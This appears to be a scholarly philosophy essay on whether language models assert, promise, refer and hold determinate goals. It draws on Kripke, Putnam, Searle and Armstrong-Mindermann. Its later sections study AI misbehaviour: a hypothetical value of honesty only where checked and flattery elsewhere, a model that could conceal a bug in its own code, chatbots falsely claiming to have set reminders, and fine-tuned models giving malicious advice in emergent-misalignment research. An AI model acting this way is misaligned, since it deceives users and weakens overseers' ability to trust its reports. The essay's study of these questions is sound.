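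Williams and Bayne prefer to say that chatbots make *proto-assertions*. They base this category on child development, since children don't go directly from babbling to full assertion. Sambrotta replies that a young child partially grasps the norms of inference, while a chatbot responds to an entirely different kind of norm, about which words occur together. This reply repeats the contrast between statistics and reasons, and it is no stronger here. But the comparison with children does have a weakness. We call a child's first claims proto-assertions partly because we know what they normally develop into, and nobody knows what a chatbot's claims will develop into.

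*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) offers another option, that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have a meaning within a game of make-believe that users play with them. Users needn't be confused about this. Mallory compares chatbots to scientific instruments and models, which also give us knowledge of the world without telling us anything in the ordinary sense. The view explains why people can learn from a chatbot without first deciding whether it has a mind. Sambrotta likes this approach and calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody takes on the commitments that come with asserting something.

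The make-believe account is less convincing when users act on a chatbot's words without imagining anything. An engineer who asks an assistant why a program crashed, reads the explanation and fixes the bug doesn't seem to be playing a game. Mallory can reply that the pretence is so habitual that we don't notice it, but pretence like that is hard to distinguish from simply understanding what the assistant wrote.

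Some speech acts require much more than others. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because a real apology requires capacities that chatbots lack. One could accept this and still think that a chatbot can state a fact. Having a goal may require even less than stating a fact, as Brandom's example of the stalking predator suggests.

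### Agents that make promises

A promise is about what the speaker will do later, so it tests both memory and responsibility. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies how chatbots respond to requests like "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it can't do this. If it agrees anyway, it makes what the paper calls an *empty commitment*, a promise that neither its tools nor the way it runs would let it keep.

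They tried 293 such requests on four open models with 8 to 14 billion weights. With no tools and no information about when they would run again, the models failed in 45.9% of their responses, by promising the impossible or claiming to have done it already. A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4%, though it also judged the responses. Giving the small models a few plain facts about their situation nearly halved their failures when they had no useful tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised a reminder without using the tool that would have set it.

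The same sentence can therefore be an empty promise in one product and a promise the system can keep in another, even with identical weights. This is a reason to specify the deployment when asking whether "the model" can make commitments. An agent with a scheduler and a file of notes can record that it owes the user a reminder, send it, and report any failure. That is most of what Ben would expect of Ana if she had promised to remind him.

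If the reminder never comes, the user can still complain only to the company. It is also unclear who would owe the reminder. Suppose the company replaces the model overnight, and the new one reads the old one's notes and sends the message at nine o'clock. A model with different weights has then kept the promise. Similarly, a new office manager takes over the last manager's promises because they belong to the job. If agents ever become answerable for their promises, the obligation may belong to a position like the manager's, which successive models can fill.

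### Conventions among groups of models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli studied whether conventions would emerge among models that interact with each other rather than with people. They had groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a shared list. The two gained points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't, and each then saw the other's choice. An agent had a record of only its own last few rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

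The groups of agents settled on a single name without central instruction. They also tended to favour particular names even when agents tested alone showed no preference, so the bias came from the interaction. When the researchers added agents that always picked a different name, a large enough minority of them could get the whole group to switch to it.

David Lewis defines a convention as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to, when a different regularity would have worked as well. Driving on the left is an example. The naming game produces something very close to this, although it is debatable whether an agent *expects* anything when its record makes one letter the most likely continuation.

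Fenoglio denies that such conventions are the models' own norms. In Fenoglio's view, they are stable patterns that count as norms only if people take them up at some stage of oversight. That requirement is too strong. If two isolated villages agree on a signal for fire, the signal is a norm before any anthropologist arrives. Fenoglio would answer that the villagers already keep track of each other's commitments and the agents don't. That is a better reason to deny that the agents have norms, and it concerns what the agents do among themselves.

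By that standard, the experiment falls short of a practice. If someone drives on the right in Britain, other drivers sound their horns, and the driver has done something wrong even if nobody gets hurt. In the experiment, the researchers' program deducts points from an agent that picks M in a group that has settled on K, but the agent's partner doesn't object or ask for an explanation. The agents are like Pettit's hunters who disagree about what counts as a "tigroo" and just shrug. People can also tell a rule that many are breaking from one that has changed, whereas in the naming game M becomes the convention as soon as enough agents pick it. This contrast isn't perfectly sharp, because human words also change meaning when enough people misuse them.

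Researchers could make the game more like a shared practice by letting the agents talk about each other's choices. We could then see whether they challenge an agent that picks M, accept the excuse that it misread the list, and treat it differently if it picks M again. Current assistants can produce such exchanges, so we would mainly want to know whether the exchanges changed what the agents did next. Even then, the agents' rule might be to pick K only until the ten-thousandth round, but British drivers' rule might likewise be to keep left only until some future date.

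## Whether words learned from text alone refer to anything

According to premise 4 of the argument against determinate goals, a text-trained model also has no contact with what its words are about. This raises the grounding problem, which is to explain what connects a word with anything outside language. It is separate from the problem raised by Kripke's sceptic, who assumes that there are tables to talk about and asks what makes "table" mean *table* and not *tabair*.

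Someone could solve either problem without solving the other. A child who learns "table" while sitting at tables has plenty of contact with them, yet everything she has done with the word also fits *tabair*. Conversely, suppose some fact about a clerk makes it true that he follows the rule "after a squiggle, write a squoggle", and no deviant rule. We would know which marks are correct, but still have no reason to think that a squiggle stands for anything.

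### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

John Searle's Chinese room (1980) resembles the clerk's case. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes and copies out the shapes the rulebook prescribes. The answers are so good that the people outside think a native speaker wrote them. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because the man runs one and doesn't understand Chinese. Critics reply that the man is only part of a system that might understand Chinese as a whole. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

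Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) is the narrower question of how a symbol inside a machine could mean something without a person to interpret it, whether or not the machine understands anything. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese would look up one string of characters, find another, look that up too, and never learn which characters refer to horses. A codebreaker might manage it, but only because she already speaks a language and knows what people tend to write about.

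Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A system that could recognise horses and stripes by sight could then learn "zebra" from the definition "a horse with stripes". So Harnad thought that some words need their own contact with the world, but others don't.

Language models turn words into lists of numbers, or vectors, which training adjusts. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that Harnad's difficulty still applies, because a model that receives only text goes from vector to vector just as the learner goes from character to character.

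### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) turned this into an argument about language models. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Bender and Koller's argument has four premises:

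1. The octopus has access only to the signals and the patterns among them.
2. The meaning of a signal is its relation to what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.
3. Nobody can work out that relation from the signals alone.
4. A language model trained on text is in the same position as the octopus.

It follows that neither the octopus nor the model learns what the words mean.

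The story makes premise 1 true by stipulation. Premise 2 is a theory of meaning that people reject if they think meaning lies largely in the relations between words.

Bender and Koller supported premise 3 by predicting that the octopus would fail to give a sensible answer if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never seen a coconut. Language models now often answer such questions well. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that the islanders might never notice the switch. This makes the octopus a better comparison for current models, but it removes the evidence that something is missing, so readers have to rely on the intuition that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own.

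Premise 4 doesn't account for a difference in scale. The octopus hears two people chatting, while a model reads trillions of words, some of them about catapults. This difference helps explain why the prediction failed, but if no amount of text could connect a word with a thing, it doesn't show that the model's words refer to anything.

Researchers disagree about whether words learned from text alone refer to anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 survey in which about half of the natural language processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

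### Whether structure can replace contact

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject premise 2 in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that, for Piantadosi and Hill, a concept gets its meaning largely from its role among other concepts. Nobody has had contact with a perpetual motion machine, because none exist, but the phrase is meaningful. People's writing reflects how they connect their concepts, so a model could learn those connections by reading.

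Millière and Buckner list several difficulties with this kind of theory. Ned Block, who developed it, was unsure whether a concept's role was its content or only helped to determine it. His version also included links to perception and action, which a text-only model lacks. And if the whole network of connections fixes every meaning, changing one belief seems to change what all of one's words mean.

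A language model represents words as points in a many-dimensional space, and an image model represents pictures similarly. Anders Søgaard makes the bolder claim that if the two arrangements have the same shape, we could lay one over the other and read off which word goes with which kind of thing. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) acknowledges experimental evidence that the two spaces can match. But the match is only partial. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) compares how language models and image models represent the attributes of everyday concepts, and finds more similarity between models of the same kind than between models of different kinds.

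Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), implies that even a perfect match of structure wouldn't determine what words refer to. An example is a language with three names, "Oslo", "Rome" and "Cairo", and two predicates, "is cold" and "is north of". The table gives the ordinary interpretation and a rival one, which shifts each name to the next city and adjusts the predicates to compensate.

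| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Rival interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" | Oslo | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Cairo |
| "Cairo" | Cairo | Oslo |
| "is cold" | true of Oslo only | true of Rome only |
| "is north of" | Oslo–Rome, Oslo–Cairo, Rome–Cairo | Rome–Cairo, Rome–Oslo, Cairo–Oslo |

"Oslo is cold" is true on the ordinary interpretation. On the rival one, "Oslo" refers to Rome and "is cold" applies to Rome, so the sentence is still true. "Cairo is north of Oslo" is false on the ordinary interpretation. On the rival one, "Cairo" refers to Oslo and "Oslo" refers to Rome, and "is north of" doesn't apply to those two cities in that order, so the sentence is still false.

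The same thing happens with every sentence in the language. Let $I$ be the ordinary interpretation and let $\pi$ be any way of rearranging the objects. Define the rival $I'$ by

$$I'(a) = \pi(I(a)), \qquad I'(P) = \{\pi(x) : x \in I(P)\}$$

for each name $a$ and each one-place predicate $P$, and treat pairs in the same way. Because $\pi$ never sends two objects to the same place, $I'(a)$ is in $I'(P)$ exactly when $I(a)$ is in $I(P)$. Three objects have six arrangements, so the ordinary interpretation has five rivals. With twenty objects it has more than two quintillion. Putnam also showed how to choose rivals that keep each sentence's truth value the same in every possible situation, so it wouldn't help to learn what would have been true if the world had been different.

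These rival interpretations are harder to detect than quus. If Jones meant the original quus, he would reveal it by answering 5 to a large enough sum, but someone who used the rival interpretation of the city names would always accept exactly the same sentences as everyone else.

Someone who thinks structure can fix reference has two replies. The first is Lewis's idea that more natural meanings are more eligible. Being north of something is a real geographical relation, whereas the rival list of pairs looks arbitrary. The second is that very little contact with the world might be enough. Suppose something fixes "is north of" to the relation of being north of. If "Oslo is north of Rome" and "Rome is north of Cairo" are both true, there is only one way to assign the three names to the three cities. This fits Harnad's zebra example, in which a few words with contact give meaning to many without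 it. But structure can't provide that first connection, so a text-only model would have to get it from somewhere else.

Contact with things has a similar weakness if it means only pointing at them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) calls the demand for referential grounding a myth, and repeats William Rapaport's joke that it is like adding a real cat to every dictionary. The cat would be as ambiguous as the terrier on Brandom's park sign. This is a good reason to doubt that pointing is enough, but it doesn't follow that words need no connection with the things they refer to.

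### Inheriting reference from other people

People can refer to Aristotle even though nobody alive has met him. According to Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980), a name begins with something like a baptism and then passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who overhears the name "Feynman" in a market can therefore use it to refer to Feynman, even if they know nothing that distinguishes him from other physicists. This view is called externalist because it holds that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind.

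Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). In a version of their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so the only thing Lucy believes about Peano is false. But her claim is still about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can get the name in much the same way, since the words it trains on already have a history of meaningful use.

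If this is right, the octopus argument fails even if nobody could work out from the signals what they refer to, because speakers can refer to things they can't identify. A word's history also distinguishes between Putnam's interpretations, because the chain of uses behind "Oslo" leads to Oslo and not to Rome. Putnam objected that a theory about causal chains is just more words, which we can reinterpret like the rest. The usual answer is that the chains themselves fix the reference, whatever our word "chain" refers to. That seems correct, because a bear can cause a footprint even if nobody has a word for causes.

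Inheritance doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, because speakers can pass on only the meaning they have. A model can inherit the meaning *table* if that is what people mean by "table", but if nothing settles whether they mean *table* or *tabair*, nothing settles it for the model either. Inherited reference also doesn't make a model reliable. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, points out that models can refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims, as Lucy did.

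Kripke added a condition that models may not meet. A speaker who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you lack that intention, so you aren't referring to the emperor. Putnam required something similar for words like "water". As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, speakers must intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as others who use the word.

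Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, accepts for the sake of argument that models have no intentions, and asks what Kripke's condition is for. People who already know the name "Obama" mostly use it automatically, without intending anything about its reference, and Koch thinks it is enough that they don't intend to use it differently. Someone learning the name needs something more to keep their future use in line with how others already use it. An intention does this for a person, and Koch thinks a model's design can do the same, because developers build models to use words as they are used in the training texts.

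This replacement for the intention explains old names but not new ones. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald point out that models can apparently introduce new names, for instance for the parts of a picture they have made from typed characters. Those names have no earlier use for the model to continue. According to Millière and Buckner, Lederman and Mahowald respond that models might have the relevant intentions, if attributing intentions to them best explains what they do. Jessica Pepp suggests that a model might instead have a more primitive ability to have a particular object in mind.

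Koch's conclusion covers only what the *words* refer to, and leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. Like Wolfendale's rumour, the words could have definite content even if the model had no goals.

### Reference from the designers' intentions

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts Koch's conclusion that the names ChatGPT uses refer, but rejects his explanation. According to the essay, training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. Similarly, a researcher counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books doesn't need to know what Kant meant.

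This comparison is unfair to Koch, because the researcher doesn't go on to use the words, whereas training produces a system that writes "Kant" where people discussing Kant would have written it. The essay's other evidence is that ChatGPT denies being built as Koch describes. But the essay grants that ChatGPT doesn't know this by introspection, and ChatGPT could at best be repeating public descriptions of its training.

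The essay explains reference by what designers intend. A father and son, both named Samuel, share an email account, and their bank's program sends a message addressed to "Samuel". No employee has either man in mind, but the name refers to just one of them, because of the form he filled in and the purpose people set the program up for. Similarly, when a thermostat correctly displays "70.3 F", it displays a truth because somebody designed it to do so. On this view, the names in a chatbot's answers refer because its designers wanted it to give true and relevant answers. If an exact copy of the chatbot came into existence by accident, its output wouldn't be true or false.

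This works better for a chatbot than for a base model, because developers build a base model to continue text whether or not the text is true. It also means that the designers, not the chatbot, set the standard for whether the chatbot uses words correctly, as with Kripke's adding machine.

### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models lack them.

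To support the first claim, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita mistakes a cricket bat in a window for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she is talking about it. Most people would still say that her statement is false, which suggests that her intention determines what "bat" means here. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of letters could belong to many possible languages. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention settles which variety she is speaking.

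They think the intentions can be implicit, and that speakers don't consciously decide what to mean. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and what she says with "bat" depends on which concept led her to speak.

Their case against models relies on how models process text. A model cuts text into tokens, which often aren't meaningful units. It gives "bat" the same vector whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. The same type of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in a model's vectors indicates that they stand for words. If someone asked Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she would consult her beliefs about the F train, whereas a model calculates which token is likely to come next.

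The point about "bat" is true only of the first step. Millière and Buckner describe how each token starts with a generic vector, which the network then repeatedly adjusts based on the surrounding words. After a few layers, "bat" in a passage about caves has a different vector from "bat" in a passage about cricket, and the difference affects what the model writes next. The other points would also count against people. Individual speech sounds have no meaning on their own, and a nerve impulse carries no label showing that it came from the ear.

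Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of implicit intentions then works against their argument. If Sita's intention consists in her speaking because of one concept rather than another, a model with distinct internal states for the two kinds of bat seems to have at least part of what she has. They can reply that Sita's concept is *about* flying mammals and the model's state isn't. But whether a model's internal states are about anything is the grounding problem, so this reply assumes what they need to show.

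Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to Mandelkern and Linzen that Lucy defers to other people only because she acquired a concept of Peano from the website, and that a model can't acquire one. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose a theory of reference that doesn't require intentions. On their theory, a system's word refers to the main causal source of the information the system received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text that uses the name comes from a famous boxer's life, then a bank's chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, but a better version could also count the conversation as a source. They also object that most effects don't represent their causes, which is a problem any purely causal theory has to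 address.

Someone might also appeal to Piantadosi and Hill to argue that a model means *and* by "and" because it uses the word according to the rules of logic. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with high and low voltage in place of true and false. The pattern amounts to the logical meaning of "and" only if the things being joined are already claims.

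Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model's outputs get their meaning from the training text in roughly the way a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier must preserve meaning, but models aren't sensitive to meaning. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If English* texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would have the same weights. Putnam's argument shows how the statistics could match, since a rival interpretation leaves every true sentence true. But a photocopier would also make identical copies of an English page and an English* page with the same marks, and the two copies would still mean different things. So the example shows that meaning doesn't depend on the weights alone, which externalists already believe.

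Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the outputs *seem* meaningful because we supply an "ersatz meaning", as we might when we read a sentence in the trail of an ant crawling through sand. If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it mentions a bat, you assume the word stands for the animal because only that would answer your question. They accept that people can gain knowledge this way. But an ant's trail is a poor comparison, because a chatbot can answer your next question too, while the trail could do so only by coincidence.

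### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière leave aside what models intend or understand, and ask whether their internal states could be about anything. They distinguish five things that people call grounding. A state that stands for dogs might have:

- *referential* grounding, a connection with actual dogs;
- *sensorimotor* grounding, a connection with images or sounds of dogs inside the system;
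- *relational* grounding, connections with other words such as "pet" and "furry";
- *communicative* grounding, which two speakers achieve by checking that they mean the same thing;
- *epistemic* grounding, a connection with stored information about dogs.

They think only referential grounding solves the problem, because sensorimotor grounding, Harnad's solution, connects one state inside the system with another without explaining what makes a mental image an image *of* a dog. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

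The abstract of the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The second condition comes from theories like Millikan's and is meant to explain why most effects don't represent their causes.

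A text-trained model can meet the first condition indirectly. People write about rain partly because it rains, so a model's states can carry information about rain. People also depend on long causal chains like this for what they know about quarks or ancient cities.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training. Suppose developers reward a model for accurate answers, and some internal state helps it answer that uranium is denser than lead. Training preserves that state because it carries information about the two metals, so carrying that information becomes the state's function. If the state later leads the model to a wrong answer about their densities, it has misrepresented them.

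It is hard to say what training selected the state *for*. If the reward depends on human raters, the state may have survived because it tracked what raters believe about uranium. Raters' beliefs mostly match the facts, just as small moving specks were mostly females for Millikan's hoverflies. Rewards based on checked results avoid this problem, but they mostly fall outside training on text alone. So the best case for grounding applies better to today's chatbots than to the models that premise 4 is about.

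Rejecting premise 4 for a base model requires their more tentative argument, that predicting text can sometimes be enough. The main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner recount that researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal state, although nobody had shown it a board. When the researchers changed the part of the state that stood for one square, the network predicted moves that would be legal in the altered position. Tracking the board helped the network predict the next move, so training plausibly selected for tracking it.

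Later studies found that the network uses many local rules that sometimes conflict. That doesn't refute the claim about content, since people's beliefs about a city's streets can also be patchy. A bigger limitation is that Othello has fixed rules, and a list of moves completely determines the position. Ordinary text determines much less about the weather or the price of bread. Millière and Buckner say it is more controversial whether language models exploit a similar correspondence with the real world.

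### Images and robot bodies

In a post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving a model images is neither necessary nor sufficient for its words to refer to anything. The model receives each image as an array of numbers for the pixels, and without the right training history, its states may represent only patterns among pixels.

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) concerns knowledge about categories, such as the fact that a crow is a kind of bird. Its experiments suggest that training with images helps models apply this knowledge but leaves the knowledge itself much the same.

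*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a clearer effect on spatial problems. The researchers took models trained on both images and text and removed a component associated with the visual training. The models then did worse on spatial problems given entirely in words, while their performance on logical problems held up. So these models were using something shaped by images even when they were given only text. In some models, however, the visual training had strengthened an internal structure that was already there, which suggests that training on text had produced part of it.

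*Seeing What Tastes Good* reports that some image models trained without text or even image labels represented the attributes of everyday concepts about as well as modern language models did. Image encoders also trained with text did better still. Images and text therefore seem to provide much of the same information and also to complement each other.

These experiments measure what information a model has and whether the model uses it. They don't measure reference, because an image model and a language model could share a structure that, by Putnam's argument, fits many different assignments of objects. Someone who thinks causal history fixes reference will say that photographs of crows provide a shorter causal chain to crows than sentences do. A shorter chain may be more reliable, but Kripke's account of names doesn't require chains to be short.

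Robots offer a better chance of meeting the second condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that attaching a language model to a robot, so that it turns spoken orders into commands for a separate controller, adds nothing to what the model's words refer to. But they view systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics differently, because these train on images, language, the positions of the robot's own limbs and records of its movements. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot to act successfully, and success, such as closing a gripper around a cup, doesn't depend on what any rater believes. This argument is based on how developers train such robots, not on experiments that show what their states represent.

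Even a robot that handles real cups successfully might lack the concept *cup*. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that artificial systems could have content that is partly or wholly alien to us, because they learn under different pressures. The state that guides the robot's gripper might represent cups, things of a graspable size, or some category people have no word for.

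## Whether a text-trained model can have determinate goals and values

The sceptic's argument about "plus" also applies to values. Suppose developers train a model to be honest, and it behaves honestly in every case that comes up in training. We can define a deviant value, honest*, in the same way as quus:

$$r \text{ is honest* in } s \iff \begin{cases} r \text{ is honest} & \text{if training included situations like } s \\ r \text{ is what the user would most like to hear} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

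If someone claims that the model values honesty, the sceptic asks what makes this true, since every honest response the model gave in training was also honest*. If the model writes "I value honesty", the sceptic can ask what "honesty" means there. If the model flatters a user in a new situation, it has either failed to be honest or succeeded in being honest*.

Quus is a philosopher's invention, but training could plausibly produce something like honest*. If raters checked every answer the model gave, "be honest" would have earned the same rewards as "be honest when someone can check, and otherwise please the user", which is how some people behave.

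Honesty is also less precise than addition. People disagree about whether a true but misleading answer is honest, so there may be no fact about whether a model that gives one has violated its value of honesty. But premise 1 allows values to be vague, and even a vague value of honesty rules out telling a patient that a bad test result was good.

People who discuss a model's values often confuse three questions: whether there is a fact about what the model values, whether anyone can find out, and whether the model values what its developers intended. A model that definitely values honest* has a value that its developers may never discover and wouldn't like if they did. On the sceptic's view, there is no fact about whether the model values honesty or honest*, so the developers have nothing to discover. Someone who fears that a model secretly values honest* therefore disagrees with the sceptic,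 because they are assuming that the model has a definite value. Even if the sceptic is right, users have reason to care what the model does when nobody can check its answers.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a mathematical version of this difficulty. They consider a machine meant to learn what a person wants from what the person does. A *reward function* $R$ gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. A *planner* $p$ turns a reward function into a *policy* $\pi$, which specifies an action for every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The machine is given the whole policy and has to work out $R$ from $p(R) = \pi$.

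Behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. For any reward function $R$ and any policy $\pi$, we can define a planner that ignores rewards and always returns $\pi$. If $\pi$ is the person's policy, then $R$ combined with this planner fits everything the person does.

The simplest case has two actions. Suppose a model finds a bug in its own code and can either report it or conceal it. It reports the bug. At least three explanations fit:

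| Agent | Reward for reporting | Reward for concealing | Planner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | Choose the highest reward | Report |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 1 | Choose the lowest reward | Report |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Report, whatever the rewards | Report |

The first agent wants to report the bug. The second wants to conceal it and always does the opposite of what it wants. The third doesn't want anything. Watching the model in more situations doesn't help, because we can extend all three explanations to every situation. To see this for the anti-rational agent, let $-p$ be the planner that does with $R$ whatever $p$ does with $-R$. Then

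$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

These three agents never behave differently from one another, so they are harder to tell apart than plus and quus, as are Putnam's rival interpretations of "Oslo" and "Rome".

The anti-rational agent seems absurdly complicated, so it is natural to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then show that the strange explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

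1. Take the simplest pair $(p, R)$ that fits the behaviour.
2. Applying $p$ to $R$ produces the policy $\pi$, which takes only a few more lines of code.
3. With a few more lines, we can turn $\pi$ into a planner $p_\pi$ that ignores rewards and always returns $\pi$. We then pair it with a reward function that is zero everywhere.

So for some small constant $c$,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(p, R) + c.$$

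A similar argument applies to an agent that gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it actually does, and 0 for anything else. This agent is perfectly rational, but we learn nothing from its goal. A sensible explanation of someone's behavior also has an anti-rational version that differs only by two added minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what the person wants from its exact opposite.

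The proof assumes a programming language in which these steps are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, much as a language with a basic word for quus makes plus look complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible explanation of a human being is more complex than the strange ones, because it would have to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

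The result is closely related to Kripke's error problem. Smith's policy is to drop the 1 whenever he should carry it. We could say that his goal is to give the sum and his planner is flawed, or that his goal is to give exactly the answers he gives and he never makes a mistake. His behaviour fits both descriptions, and the second is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People can't get these assumptions from observation alone, but they need them to judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree in those judgments.

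Armstrong and Mindermann, however, write of a "true decomposition" that the observer can't identify, so unlike the sceptic, they assume there is a fact about what the person wants. Their theorem supports the sceptic only if nothing besides behaviour could determine a goal.

They suggest in an appendix that an agent's inner workings might help reveal its goals. For example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confidence. These opposite goals lead to the same move. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would first need to know that the quantity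 we call "probability of winning" really represents her probability of winning, which is the grounding problem again.

Besides observing a language model's behaviour, we know how training produced it. Training keeps mechanisms that lead to rewarded outputs, and it is hard to see why it would build a representation of a goal along with machinery that always frustrates that goal. This gives us an independent reason to reject the anti-rational explanation. It gives us little reason to think the model's goal is honesty rather than pleasing the raters, if both would have earned the same rewards.

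### What models learn from narrow lessons

Researchers can fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) and see how it responds to new cases. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result they called *emergent misalignment*.

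In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad advice about cars for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice in the same areas had no such effect. Misalignment also appeared when they rewarded a model for incorrect answers without showing it any examples.

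In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a model was trained on examples that fit both "give bad advice about cars" and "be harmful", and it then behaved as if it had learned the second. The paper reports that a survey of experts had failed to predict this result. Models could learn the narrow rule, but the broad one was more stable and more efficient. This complicates the view that a model's rule is the simplest one that fits its training examples, because it evidently wasn't obvious even to experts which rule was simpler for the network.

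Even harmless examples can have this effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models also became somewhat misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Betley and colleagues later described a similar effect, which they called "weird generalization". They trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it started answering unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

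The patterns that models fall into are at least familiar to people. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's internal states into about 2.1 million features, looked for those that had become more active after the bad training, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers can identify the relevant part of a model's internal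 state before any misaligned training, which is better evidence that it causes the change.

So a few examples don't have to fix a value from scratch, because the model has already learned from human writing what sort of character gives dangerous advice. A learner that judged similarity very differently from people might have generalised from bad advice about cars to answers with a prime number of words. The model's behaviour therefore suggests that it learned from text some of the categories people use to judge what counts as going on in the same way. This doesn't refute the sceptic, who can still ask why the model's rule isn't to behave like a villain only until 2040.

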